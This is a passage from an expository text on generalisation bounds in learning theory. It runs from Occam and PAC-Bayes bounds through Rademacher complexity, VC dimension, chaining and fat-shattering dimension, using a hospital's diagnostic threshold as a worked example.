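With 1,000 thresholds and 10,000 records, this bound is 0.023 + 0.014 = 0.037, while doubling the largest gap gives 0.046. So 10,000 records are enough to guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.04, which the doubled bound narrowly failed to show.

Taking the logarithm of M helps little when M is exponential in the number of adjustable parameters. Alquier considers a small neural network that classifies greyscale images of 100 × 100 pixels, with 100 hidden units and every weight equal to −1 or +1. There are 2^1,000,100 such networks, so ln M is about 693,000. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 images, the formula bounds its risk by 5.9 (Alquier prints 13.58, which appears to be a slip). This bound is uninformative because risk never exceeds 1. A million images would reduce it to 0.59, still worse than guessing. The union bound over a finite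 class is useful only when ln M is well below n.

The union bound may also be far too large for a class of moderate size. If a class contains a million copies of the textbook threshold, they all have the same gap, so the single-predictor margin of 0.0122 holds for all of them. If the class instead contains a million independent coin-tossing predictors, the largest gap on 10,000 records is about 0.024 on average. The union bound gives 0.029 in both cases because the only property of the class it uses is its size, M. It is valid for every class of that size and every distribution of patients, but the gap in a given problem may be much smaller. Real classes tend to lie between these extremes. For example, two neighbouring thresholds disagree only about the few patients whose marker levels fall between them, so their gaps are nearly equal.

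### Unequal weights and description length

The proof gives each predictor a share δ/M of the allowed failure probability, but the shares need not be equal. Let P(h) be nonnegative weights that add up to at most 1, chosen before the hospital sees the records. If predictor h gets the share δP(h), the failure probabilities still add up to at most δ, and with probability at least 1−δ every h satisfies

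> L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

This is often called the *Occam bound*. The weights are called a *prior*, although van Erven (2014) points out in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* that they need not express anyone's prior beliefs. The bound is valid for any weights, and a bad choice only makes it loose.

Suppose the hospital gives half the weight to the textbook threshold and spreads the other half evenly over the other 999. The margin for the textbook threshold falls from 0.0223 to 0.0136, close to what it would be if the hospital had considered no other threshold. The margin for each of the others rises only to 0.0230. Favouring a few plausible predictors barely widens the margins for the rest, again because the margin depends on the weight only through a logarithm.

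The class may now be infinite if the hospital can list the predictors in some order. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) gives the i-th predictor the weight 6/(π²i²). These weights add up to 1, and ln(1/P(h)) is about 2 ln i + 0.5. The complexity term now depends on the chosen predictor's position in the list, not on the list's length.

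Weights also correspond to codes. Suppose that every predictor has a binary description and that no description is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where one ends. If the description of h has b(h) bits, the numbers 2^(−b(h)) add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so they can serve as weights. Then ln(1/P(h)) = b(h) ln 2, and the bound becomes

> L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √((b(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

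With 10,000 records, a margin of 0.1 allows a description of up to 284 bits, or about 35 bytes. Suppose one rule takes 10 bits to describe and errs on 8% of the records, and another takes 200 bits and errs on 7%. The bound on the risk is 0.102 for the first and 0.154 for the second, so the shorter rule has the better guarantee despite its extra errors. Alquier connects this trade-off to Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, which adds a penalty to a classifier's errors based on the length of its shortest description. The same formula gives bounds for compressed language models, whose descriptions are many millions of bits long.

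Description length matters because the hospital must fix the language before seeing the data. Any predictor has a short description in some language, but no language has short descriptions for everything, since at most 2^k predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A search through the data is therefore unlikely to find a bad predictor that has a short description and fits the data well. The proof uses simplicity in no other way, so the bound would work equally well with a language that gave the shortest descriptions to the most convoluted rules.

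### Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound

Weighting does not solve the problem of near-copies. A hospital that lists each threshold twice must still split its weight between the two copies, and if the thresholds can be any real number, nearly all of them must get weight zero. *PAC-Bayes* bounds address both problems by bounding the average risk of a distribution over predictors. The name combines "probably approximately correct" with the Bayesian terms "prior" and "posterior". Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, date the approach to the late 1990s, when John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester wrote the first papers. The version below comes from Olivier Catoni.

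Suppose that the hospital draws a threshold at random from a distribution Q for each new patient. Q, the *posterior*, may depend on the records in any way. Let L(Q) and L̂(Q) be the averages of L(h) and L̂(h) when h is drawn from Q. The prior P is a distribution fixed in advance, as before. The complexity term will be the *KL divergence* of Q from P, which for a finite or countable class is

> KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

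It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on predictors to which P gives little weight.

The proof begins with Hoeffding's lemma for one fixed predictor. Each record contributes 1/n of the average, so using λ/n in the lemma for each of the n records gives, for any λ > 0,

> E exp(λ(L(h) − L̂(h))) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

Next, let W be the average of exp(λ(L(h) − L̂(h))) over predictors drawn from P. Since P does not depend on the records, we may exchange the two averages, and the expectation of W over samples is also at most exp(λ²/(8n)). By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1−δ,

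> W ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)) / δ.

It remains to get from P to Q. For every function f on the class and every distribution Q, a formula by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan implies that

> (average of f under Q) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of exp(f) under P).

To see why, rewrite the average of exp(f) under P as an average under Q by multiplying by P(h)/Q(h). The average of exp(f − ln(Q/P)) under Q is then at most the average of exp(f) under P. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, which gives the inequality. Taking f(h) = λ(L(h) − L̂(h)), inserting the bound on W and dividing by λ gives Catoni's bound:

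> L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

With probability at least 1−δ, this holds for all Q at once. The proof needs no union bound over distributions, because the only random quantity it has to control, W, does not depend on Q.

If Q puts all its weight on one predictor h, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)), the complexity term of the Occam bound. If P is uniform over M predictors and Q is uniform over k of them, the divergence is ln(M/k), so near-copies no longer enlarge the bound. Suppose the hospital decides in advance to draw at random from the 50 thresholds with the fewest errors on the records. The divergence is then ln 20 instead of ln 1,000, and with the best λ the margin is 0.0173 instead of 0.0223. The average empirical risk of the 50 is a little higher than that of the best one, but if they are close neighbours, this increase may well be smaller than the reduction in the margin.

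### The price of choosing λ

Write K for KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ). The expression λ/(8n) + K/λ is smallest at λ = √(8nK), where both terms are equal and

> L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

This has the same form as the union bound and the Occam bound. Chugg and colleagues stress the order of the statement, in which P, δ, n and λ are fixed first, then the sample is drawn, and then Q is chosen. Each λ has its own set of samples on which the bound fails, and that set has probability at most δ. A hospital that picks λ to get the smallest bound on its own records therefore has the same problem as one that picks a predictor this way.

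The restriction doesn't weaken the bound if KL(Q‖P) is known in advance, as it is for the 50 thresholds, or if the bound is for single predictors in a countable class. In the second case, as van Erven shows, the hospital can give each predictor h its own λ before seeing the records, because the best λ for h depends only on P(h), δ and n. But in general Q, and therefore the divergence, depends on the records, and then a bound without a fixed λ is looser than one with the best λ.

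One way to let the hospital choose λ after seeing the records is to apply the bound to every λ in a finite grid, which adds the logarithm of the grid's size to K. For 10,000 records, the grid 1, 2, …, n adds ln n ≈ 9.2, while the ten powers of e between 1 and n add only ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Rounding λ to a power of e also loosens the bound a little. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues put this loss at a constant factor of e, but for Catoni's bound it is much smaller. If λ is r times its best value, the bound is (r + 1/r)/2 times its minimum, and the nearest power of e is off by a factor of at most √e, so the loss is at most 13%. For a posterior concentrated on one of a million equally weighted predictors, the bound is 0.0290 with the best fixed λ and 0.0311 if the hospital picks λ from the powers of e after seeing the records.

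Another method divides up the possible samples instead of the values of λ. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) groups samples according to the quantities that determine the best λ, fixes one λ for each group and takes a union bound over the groups. This gives an explicit formula without λ, which a grid of λ values does not always allow.

Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, avoids λ altogether by starting from a different exponential moment. Instead of the gap, Maurer's proof uses n times the KL divergence between two coins, one with the empirical risk as its error probability and the other with the true risk. The expected exponential of this quantity is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8. The rest of the proof is much as before, and it implies that

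> L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln(2√n)) / (2n)).

For the posterior on one of a million predictors, this is 0.0332. Maurer also proves that for 0-1 losses the exponential moment is at least √n (unless the risk is 0 or 1), so this line of proof cannot avoid a term of order ln n. The note leaves open whether another proof could avoid it without making the divergence term larger. The difference between these versions is minor when the divergence is in the hundreds or thousands.

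The sample size also has to be fixed in advance in Catoni's bound. A hospital that keeps collecting records until the bound looks good enough has no valid guarantee. Chugg and colleagues prove a version that holds at every sample size t simultaneously:

> L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ λ/(8n) + (n/t) · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ,

where n is now just a planning value. At t = n the bound is exactly as tight as before. But the first term never shrinks, so if λ was optimal for n records, the margin can never fall below half of its planned value, however many records arrive (for a fixed divergence).

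### How much weight the prior must give to good predictors

For a given λ, the posterior that minimises Catoni's bound on the risk L(Q) gives each predictor a weight proportional to P(h) exp(−λL̂(h)). This is the *Gibbs posterior*. Putting it into the bound gives

> L(Q) ≤ −(1/λ) ln(average of exp(−λL̂(h)) under P) + λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, work through a case with just two predictors. One makes no errors on 500 records, and the other errs on half of them. The prior gives each a weight of 1/2, with δ = 0.05 and λ = 100 (they write λ for the reciprocal, 0.01). The average in the first term is (1 + exp(−50))/2, which is practically 1/2, so the three terms are

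> ln(2)/100 + 100/4,000 + ln(20)/100 = 0.0069 + 0.0250 + 0.0300 = 0.062.

The bad predictor gets a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²² in the posterior, so it contributes almost nothing to the risk. Its only effect is to take up half of the prior, which adds 0.0069 to the bound. With the best λ, about 121, the bound would be 0.061, so the round value used for λ was a good choice.

Under the prior itself, the average empirical risk is 1/4. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare this with a prior that puts all its weight on a single predictor with an empirical risk of 0.1. This second prior has a lower average risk but a worse bound, 0.155, because the posterior cannot shift weight to a better predictor. A prior's quality therefore depends on how much weight it gives to the best predictors, and its average performance is a poor guide.

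The formula also shows how much prior weight good predictors need. For the bound to certify a risk of ε, the average of exp(−λL̂(h)) under P must be at least exp(−2nε²)/δ, whatever the value of λ. With 500 records, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the prior must therefore give at least about 0.0009 of its weight to predictors that err on at most 10% of the records. Even this small weight can be very hard to achieve in a class with millions of parameters, where nearly all predictors are no better than guessing. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that for a broad family of PAC-Bayes bounds, including Catoni's, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the empirical risk is distributed under the prior. They conclude that such a bound does little to explain why a predictor generalises unless something else explains why the prior was good.

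### The expected gap and mutual information

The same change of measure gives a bound on the expected gap of a learned predictor ĥ. Compare two ways of pairing a predictor with a sample. In the first, ĥ is paired with the sample that produced it, and in the second with a fresh, independent one. The KL divergence of the first distribution from the second is the *mutual information* I between the sample and ĥ, which measures how much the choice of predictor reveals about the records. In the second pairing, predictor and sample are independent, so Hoeffding's lemma applies. The change of measure therefore gives λ · E(L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)) ≤ I + λ²/(8n). Since I is a fixed number that does not vary with the sample, we may now choose the best λ without paying for it, and

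> E(L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)) ≤ √(I / (2n)).

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, introduced this kind of bound for an analyst who looks at the data before deciding which of finitely many results to report, and Xu and Raginsky extended it to infinite classes. If the hospital ignores the records when it chooses a threshold, I is zero and so is the expected gap. If it chooses among M thresholds by any method, I is at most ln M. For 1,000 thresholds and 10,000 records, the expected gap is then at most 0.0186, and so is the expected excess risk of ERM.

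The bound is nearly exact for pure noise. Russo and Zou consider an analyst who reports the largest of m independent normal estimates with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The information is ln m, the bound on the expected error is σ√(2 ln m), and the ratio of the expected error to the bound approaches 1 as m grows. The 1,000 coin-tossing predictors nearly fit this case. On 10,000 records, the best of them has an expected gap of about 0.0162, compared with the bound of 0.0186. Reporting one of the ten best at random lowers the information to ln 100 and the bound to 0.0152.

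A guarantee on average is weaker than one that holds with probability 1−δ. To obtain the stronger guarantee from the information I alone, Xu and Raginsky need 2(I/δ + ln(2/δ))/ε² records for a margin of ε. For 1,000 thresholds, a margin of 0.04 and δ = 0.05, taking I to be ln 1,000, this is about 177,000 records, whereas the union bound needs 3,300 for the same guarantee. Alquier also notes that the hospital cannot compute I, which depends on the unknown distribution of patients, so the hospital must use an upper bound such as ln M instead.

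The information can also be large when the gap is small. Suppose that the marker level varies continuously and the hospital sets its threshold at the exact average level of its sick patients. Every digit of the threshold depends on the records, so I is infinite and the bound is useless. Rounding the threshold to three decimals would make I finite and change hardly any diagnoses. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, list this among the known defects of such bounds. Another is that a bound with constant information shrinks like 1/√n even when the true gap shrinks like 1/n. They also discuss convex learning problems that Mahdi Haghifam and colleagues constructed in 2023. Each information-theoretic bound then known fails to tend to zero as n grows on at least one of these problems. Wang and Mao obtain bounds that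 do tend to zero on such a problem by using the learner's stability, which measures how little its losses change when one record is replaced.

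## Upper bounds for infinite classes

The hospital's list of 1,000 thresholds was a convenience. Marker levels are real numbers, and the best threshold could be any of them. With infinitely many thresholds, ln M is infinite, so the union bound is useless. Unequal weights don't fix this, because nearly all of the thresholds would have weight zero.

If all 10,000 records have different marker levels, these infinitely many thresholds produce only 10,001 different patterns of answers on the records, because moving a threshold within the gap between two neighbouring levels changes no answer. The natural logarithm of 10,001 is about 9.2, compared with 13.8 for a class of a million predictors.

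The union bound still does not apply to these patterns directly. The hospital learns which patterns are possible only by looking at the records, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a predictor fixed in advance. Two thresholds that agree on every record also have the same empirical risk but not necessarily the same risk, because future patients may have marker levels between the two thresholds. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis dealt with both problems in 1971 by comparing the sample with a second, imaginary one.

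### Symmetrisation

The version of the argument in Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar's textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* bounds the expected value of the largest gap L(h) − L̂(h) in the class. Imagine that the hospital draws another n records from the same distribution, and let L̂′(h) be the empirical risk on this *ghost sample*. The risk L(h) is the average of L̂′(h) over all possible ghost samples. Since the maximum of some averages is never larger than the average of the maxima,

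> E max (L(h) − L̂(h)) ≤ E max (L̂′(h) − L̂(h)),

where each maximum is over all h in the class. The unknown risk has disappeared, and the right side depends only on how the predictors behave on 2n points.

Now pair the i-th real record with the i-th ghost record. Both come from the same distribution, so exchanging them does not affect the expectation. An exchange reverses the sign of the difference between their losses, ℓᵢ′(h) − ℓᵢ(h). We can therefore toss a fair coin for each pair and multiply the difference by a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1. Splitting the result into a real part and a ghost part, which have the same distribution, gives

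> E max (1/n) Σ σᵢ(ℓᵢ′(h) − ℓᵢ(h)) ≤ 2 E max (1/n) Σ σᵢℓᵢ(h).

The expectation on the right, without the factor 2, is the *Rademacher complexity* of the losses. For yes/no predictors it is more convenient to work with the answers themselves. Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and define the Rademacher complexity of the class as

> R(H) = E max (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ).

The 0-1 loss on a record with input xᵢ and diagnosis yᵢ is (1 − yᵢh(xᵢ))/2. Multiplied by a random sign, the constant 1/2 averages to zero, and a random sign multiplied by yᵢ is still a random sign. The complexity of the losses is therefore R(H)/2. This cancels the factor 2 from symmetrisation, so the expected largest gap is at most R(H).

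McDiarmid's inequality, applied to the largest gap as before, supplies the confidence term. With probability at least 1−δ, every h in the class satisfies

> L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + R(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

### What Rademacher complexity measures

R(H) measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Suppose the hospital replaces every diagnosis with a coin flip and runs ERM on the result. If the best predictor gets a fraction e of the flips wrong, its correlation with them is 1 − 2e, and R(H) is the average of this correlation. A single predictor has complexity zero, and so does a class of a million copies of the textbook threshold. For that class, the margin falls from the union bound's 0.029 to 0.0122, the same as for a single predictor. At the other extreme, the class of all assignments of "even" and "odd" to student ID numbers fits any coin flips perfectly, so its complexity is 1 when all the students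 in the sample are different.

For thresholds, we can calculate the complexity from a random walk, which we get by sorting the records by marker level and adding up their random signs one by one. The best threshold cuts the records at the lowest point of the walk, and the standard formula for the extremes of a random walk gives R(H) ≈ 1.6/√n. For 10,000 records this is 0.016, so the best threshold still gets 49.2% of the coin flips wrong. The total margin is 0.016 + 0.012 = 0.028, which covers every real threshold and is slightly smaller than the union bound's margin for a million of them.

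Symmetrisation loosens the bound, however. For any class and any distribution of marker levels, if the diagnoses really are fair coin flips, every predictor has risk 1/2 and the expected largest gap is exactly R(H)/2. R(H) then overstates the expected largest gap by only a factor of two.

The hospital can also estimate the complexity from its own marker levels, without knowing their distribution. A second application of McDiarmid's inequality shows that the complexity on a particular sample is close to its average. Mohri and colleagues obtain a bound that uses the sample's own complexity, with a confidence term of 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.041, up from 0.012. Computing the complexity means solving an ERM problem for random labels, which is easy for thresholds but computationally hard for some other classes. For those, a bound that only requires counting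 is more practical.

### Massart's lemma

On a given sample, each predictor is just a list of n answers. Pascal Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of a finite set of such lists. Let A be a set of N vectors in n dimensions, each with Euclidean length at most r. Then

> E max (1/n) Σ σᵢaᵢ ≤ r√(2 ln N)/n,

where the maximum is over all vectors a in A. A list of n answers, each +1 or −1, has length √n, so for N patterns of answers the bound is √(2 ln N / n).

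The proof resembles the derivation of Hoeffding's inequality. For any λ > 0,

> exp(λ E max Σ σᵢaᵢ) ≤ E exp(λ max Σ σᵢaᵢ)
>
> ≤ sum over a in A of E exp(λ Σ σᵢaᵢ)
>
> ≤ N exp(λ²r²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential is convex. The second replaces the largest of N positive numbers by their sum, which serves as the union bound. The third uses Hoeffding's lemma. The signs are independent, so the exponential moment of the sum is the product of the exponential moments of the terms σᵢaᵢ. Each term has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 2|aᵢ|, so the lemma bounds its exponential moment by exp(λ²(2aᵢ)²/8) = exp(λ²aᵢ²/2), and the squares aᵢ² add up to at most r². Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives the bound ln N/λ + λr²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N)/r, where it equals r√(2 ln N).

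Here Hoeffding's lemma bounds random signs instead of losses. A random sign is a fair coin, the case in which the constant 1/8 cannot be lowered, and the best λ for 10,001 patterns on 10,000 records is only 0.043, so the third inequality loses almost nothing. However, Massart's lemma gives 0.043 for thresholds, while the true complexity is 0.016. The first two inequalities contribute about equally to this gap. The first gives extra weight to the rare sequences of signs that some threshold fits unusually well, and the second counts all 10,001 patterns separately, though many are nearly the same.

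### VC dimension

To use Massart's lemma for other classes, we need to count the patterns they produce. The *growth function* of a class is the largest number of patterns it can produce on n points. It is at most 2^n, and if it equals 2^n, the lemma gives a bound of √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, which is too large to be useful. The growth function of most simple classes is far smaller, and a single number is enough to show this.

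A class *shatters* a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The *VC dimension* d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class need not shatter every set of that size. Thresholds shatter any single point, since the threshold can lie below or above it. They do not shatter two points, because no threshold gives "yes" for the lower level and "no" for the higher one, so their VC dimension is 1. If the hospital instead answers "yes" when the marker lies inside some interval, it can label two points in all four ways. With three points, it can't answer "yes" for the outer two and "no" for the middle one, so intervals have VC dimension 2.

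Mohri and colleagues work out the VC dimension of further classes. Rules that compare a weighted sum of k markers with a cut-off have VC dimension k + 1, and axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. In these examples the dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not in general. The rule "yes if sin(ωx) is positive" has one parameter, ω, but infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can fit any labels on suitably chosen points. Convex polygons with no limit on the number of sides also have infinite VC dimension, since they can pick out any subset of points on a circle.

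### Sauer's lemma

*Sauer's lemma* bounds the growth function of a class with VC dimension d. On n points, the number of patterns is at most

> C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n, and the inequality holds for n ≥ d. For thresholds the sum is 1 + n, the exact number of patterns. It is also exact for intervals.

The proof removes one point and uses induction. Each pattern on the remaining n−1 points extends to the removed point in one way or both, so the number of patterns on n points is the number on n−1 points plus the number that extend in both ways. The patterns on n−1 points have VC dimension at most d. Those that extend in both ways have VC dimension at most d−1, because if they shatter some set, the full class shatters that set together with the removed point. Applying the induction hypothesis to both and adding the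 binomial coefficients with Pascal's rule gives the sum for n points.

The number of patterns is therefore 2^n for every n if d is infinite, and eventually grows no faster than n^d if d is finite. Suppose the hospital combines nine blood markers in a weighted sum, so that d = 10. On 10,000 records, this class has at most about 2 × 10³⁴ patterns out of roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ possible ones.

Putting Sauer's lemma into Massart's gives R(H) ≤ √(2d ln(en/d)/n), and so with probability at least 1−δ every h in the class satisfies

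> L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(2d ln(en/d)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, ln(en/d) is 7.91 and the complexity term is √(20 × 7.91/10,000) ≈ 0.126, about ten times the confidence term. The full margin with δ = 0.05 is 0.138, and the expected excess risk of ERM is at most 0.126. Applying the union bound to the patterns on the real and ghost samples together gives a bound of the same form with larger constants. Mohri and colleagues' version has a margin of √((8d ln(2en/d) + 8 ln(4/δ))/n), or 0.269 in this example, so with this bound the hospital would need about four times as many records for the same guarantee.

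Finite VC dimension is also necessary. *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) states that three conditions are equivalent for yes/no predictors and the 0-1 loss: the class has finite VC dimension, its largest gap tends to zero at a rate that holds for every distribution, and some learner can match the best predictor in the class on every distribution.

### Chaining

Because of the factor ln(en/d), the bound shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√n. To reduce it from 0.126 to 0.0126, the hospital would need 1.65 million records, instead of the million that a 1/√n rate would require. For thresholds, we already know that this logarithm comes from the proof, because the true complexity is 1.6/√n. *Chaining*, a method that Richard Dudley applied to such problems in 1978, removes the logarithm for every class of finite VC dimension.

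Massart's lemma gives a loose bound when many patterns are nearly the same. Chaining first approximates every pattern by a member of a small, coarse set, then corrects the approximation using a finer set, and so on until nothing is left to correct. The corrections at each stage form a finite set, so Massart's lemma bounds their contribution. Later stages have more possible corrections, but these are shorter, and the lemma's bound is proportional to the vectors' length and depends only weakly on their number.

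For thresholds, we sort the 10,000 records and start with a threshold below all of them. The first stage either leaves it there or moves it up past 5,000 records. The second either leaves it in place or moves it up past the next 2,500, and the step keeps halving. About 14 stages are enough to reach any position. At stage j, a move changes the answers for n/2^j records from +1 to −1, so the correction has length 2√(n/2^j), and there are 2^(j−1) places where it can happen. The table gives the contributions from Massart's lemma, counting "no move" as one more possible correction.

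| Stage | Records whose answer changes | Possible moves | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 4 | 0.013 |
| 5 | about 313 | 16 | 0.008 |
| 10 | about 10 | 512 | 0.002 |
| All 14 stages | | | 0.088 |

With more records, there are more stages, but their contributions shrink so quickly that the total never exceeds about 9/√n. The logarithm is gone. (At n = 10,000, though, the total of 0.088 is twice what Massart's lemma gives when applied once to all 10,001 patterns.)

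A general class has no natural order in which to halve the steps, so a bound is needed on how many patterns are enough to approximate all the others. David Haussler proved in 1995 that, for a class of VC dimension d, one can choose at most (C/ε)^d patterns so that every pattern disagrees with one of them on at most a fraction ε of the records. Here C is a universal constant, and the bound does not depend on the number of records. When ε halves from one stage to the next, each stage contributes a term of order √(d/n) times √(ε ln(C/ε)), and these terms sum to a constant times √(d/n). Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) note in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* that Dudley's earlier, slightly larger bound also gives this order.

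*High Dimensional Estimation under Weak Moment Assumptions* (2020) first derives a rate of √(ln(n+1)/n) for estimating a whole distribution function from a sample, a problem about thresholds, and then gives the bound without the logarithm for all classes of finite VC dimension. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's original argument needs on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² records to make every gap at most ε. In *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) credit the combined work of Dudley, Haussler and Michel Talagrand with reducing this to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², which is the best possible order.

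### The constant in front of √(d/n)

Textbooks often leave the constant in the chaining bound unspecified. Mathiasen and colleagues give an explicit one, R(H) ≤ 60√(d/n), which they need for a learner that does better when L* is small. For d = 10 and 10,000 records, this bound is 1.9, which is uninformative because a Rademacher complexity can't exceed 1. The bound with the logarithm gives 0.126 for the same values. With a constant of 60, the chaining bound reaches 0.126 only at about 2.3 million records.

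The chaining bound is the larger of the two at any realistic sample size. It is smaller only if 60 is less than √(2 ln(en/d)), which requires n/d to exceed e^1799, or about 10^781. The last column of the table gives the smaller constant that would make the two bounds equal when d = 10.

| Records n | Bound with the logarithm | 60√(d/n) | Constant at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.126 | 1.90 | 4.0 |
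| 1,000,000 | 0.0158 | 0.190 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00062 | 0.0060 | 6.2 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.000023 | 0.00019 | 7.3 |

The 60 comes from carrying the constants through a textbook argument by Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi without trying to make them small, so it is not a property of the classes themselves. For thresholds, where d = 1, the true constant is 1.6, and the simple chain above gave 9. Even with a constant of 9, the chaining bound would be larger than the bound with the logarithm until n/d reached about 10¹⁷. Removing the logarithm matters for the theory of the rate because the upper bound can then match a lower bound of order √(d/n). For a hospital with 10,000 records, the bound with the logarithm is smaller and therefore more useful.

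### Real-valued losses

Suppose the hospital predicts a probability of disease instead of "yes" or "no", and considers every nondecreasing function of the marker level with values in [0,1]. It measures error by the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome (0 or 1). The VC dimension no longer applies, because the losses can take more than two values. Counting patterns does not work either, because even a single record has infinitely many possible losses.

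The usual replacement for the VC dimension, the *fat-shattering dimension*, ignores differences below a chosen scale γ. A class fat-shatters the points x₁, …, x_k at scale γ if there are fixed levels r₁, …, r_k such that, for every way of labelling the points "high" or "low", some function f in the class has f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ/2 at every high point and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ/2 at every low point. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class fat-shatters. For functions with values 0 and 1 and γ = 1, it equals the VC dimension.

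For the hospital's non-decreasing functions, neighbouring levels must be at least γ apart, because otherwise no function in the class could be high at one point and low at the next. At most 1/γ such levels fit into [0,1], so the dimension is 10 at γ = 0.1 and 100 at γ = 0.01. The absolute losses have the same dimensions, because changing the outcome from 0 to 1 only changes the loss from f(x) to 1 − f(x).

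Differences smaller than γ can still cause a gap of almost γ. The class of all functions with values strictly between 0 and γ fat-shatters nothing at scale γ, so its dimension at that scale is zero. But it contains functions that are nearly 0 on every record and nearly γ everywhere else. If marker levels vary continuously, such a function has an expected value almost γ above its average on the records, regardless of the number of records. The dimension at scale γ can therefore guarantee an error of γ + ε at best, where more data can reduce ε but not γ.

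Alon and colleagues proved in October 2026 that a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough for any class of functions with values in [−1,1] and finite fat-shattering dimension d at scale γ. This is the same order of sample size as for yes/no predictors. With probability at least 1−δ, every function's average on the sample is then within γ + ε of its expected value.

No earlier result had both the right error and the right sample size. Bounds from the 1990s guaranteed only an error of Cγ + ε, with a constant C greater than 1, and had extra logarithms in the sample size. Roberto Colomboni, Emmanuel Esposito and Andrea Paudice removed the logarithms in 2025 but kept the constant C. In 2026 Shashaank Aiyer and others reduced the error to γ + ε but did not reduce the sample size. A constant in front of γ is worse than one in front of √(d/n), because more data does not shrink the γ term. The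 standard chaining bound gives an error of 4γ + ε, so to bring 4γ down to 0.1, the hospital would have to work at scale 0.025, where its class has dimension 40 instead of 10.

The factor of 4 arises because chaining can't refine its approximations indefinitely. A bound on the dimension at scale γ gives finite approximating sets only for distances above γ/2. If two successive approximations lie at distances R and r from the same function, the correction from one to the next can be as large as R + r. As both distances approach γ/2, this limit approaches γ rather than zero. Alon and colleagues avoid this by moving each new approximation towards the previous one. A geometric lemma, which they credit to ChatGPT, shows that the new approximation can stay within r of all the functions it has to cover while lying at most √(R² − r²) from the old one. For R = 0.11 and r = 0.10, this reduces the limit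 on the correction from 0.21 to 0.046. The limit tends to zero as R and r approach each other. The final error is γ/2, which symmetrisation doubles to γ.

They also prove a matching lower bound. Each function in their hard class is the sum of a slightly scaled-down function from a yes/no class of VC dimension d and an arbitrary function whose values vary by less than γ. The arbitrary function does not raise the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, but it can be low on the sample and high elsewhere, which contributes an error of γ. The yes/no part needs a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² to keep its own error below ε. No better guarantee is therefore possible from the dimension at scale γ alone, though a class that is also simple at finer scales may allow one.

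### Predictors that are undefined on some inputs

Every bound so far controls the largest gap in the class. Some classes are easy to learn even though no such bound holds. A *partial concept class* contains predictors that may be undefined on some inputs, and an undefined answer counts as an error. Such classes can express a margin. For example, a hospital could consider thresholds that give no answer for marker levels close to the cut-off. A threshold then performs well only if few patients fall in that zone. The VC dimension of a partial class is the size of the largest set of points on which the class produces every pattern of "yes" and "no", with no undefined answers.

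ERM can fail on a class of partially defined predictors even when its VC dimension is zero. For every set A of marker levels, let the class contain a predictor that outputs "yes" on A and is undefined elsewhere. No predictor outputs "no", so the VC dimension is zero. Suppose all patients are sick. The predictor with every possible level in A has zero risk. The predictor with only the recorded levels in A has zero empirical risk, but its risk is 1 if levels vary continuously. ERM may return either, and the largest gap between risk and empirical risk is 1 for every sample size. A learner that ignores the undefined outputs and always predicts "yes" makes no errors.

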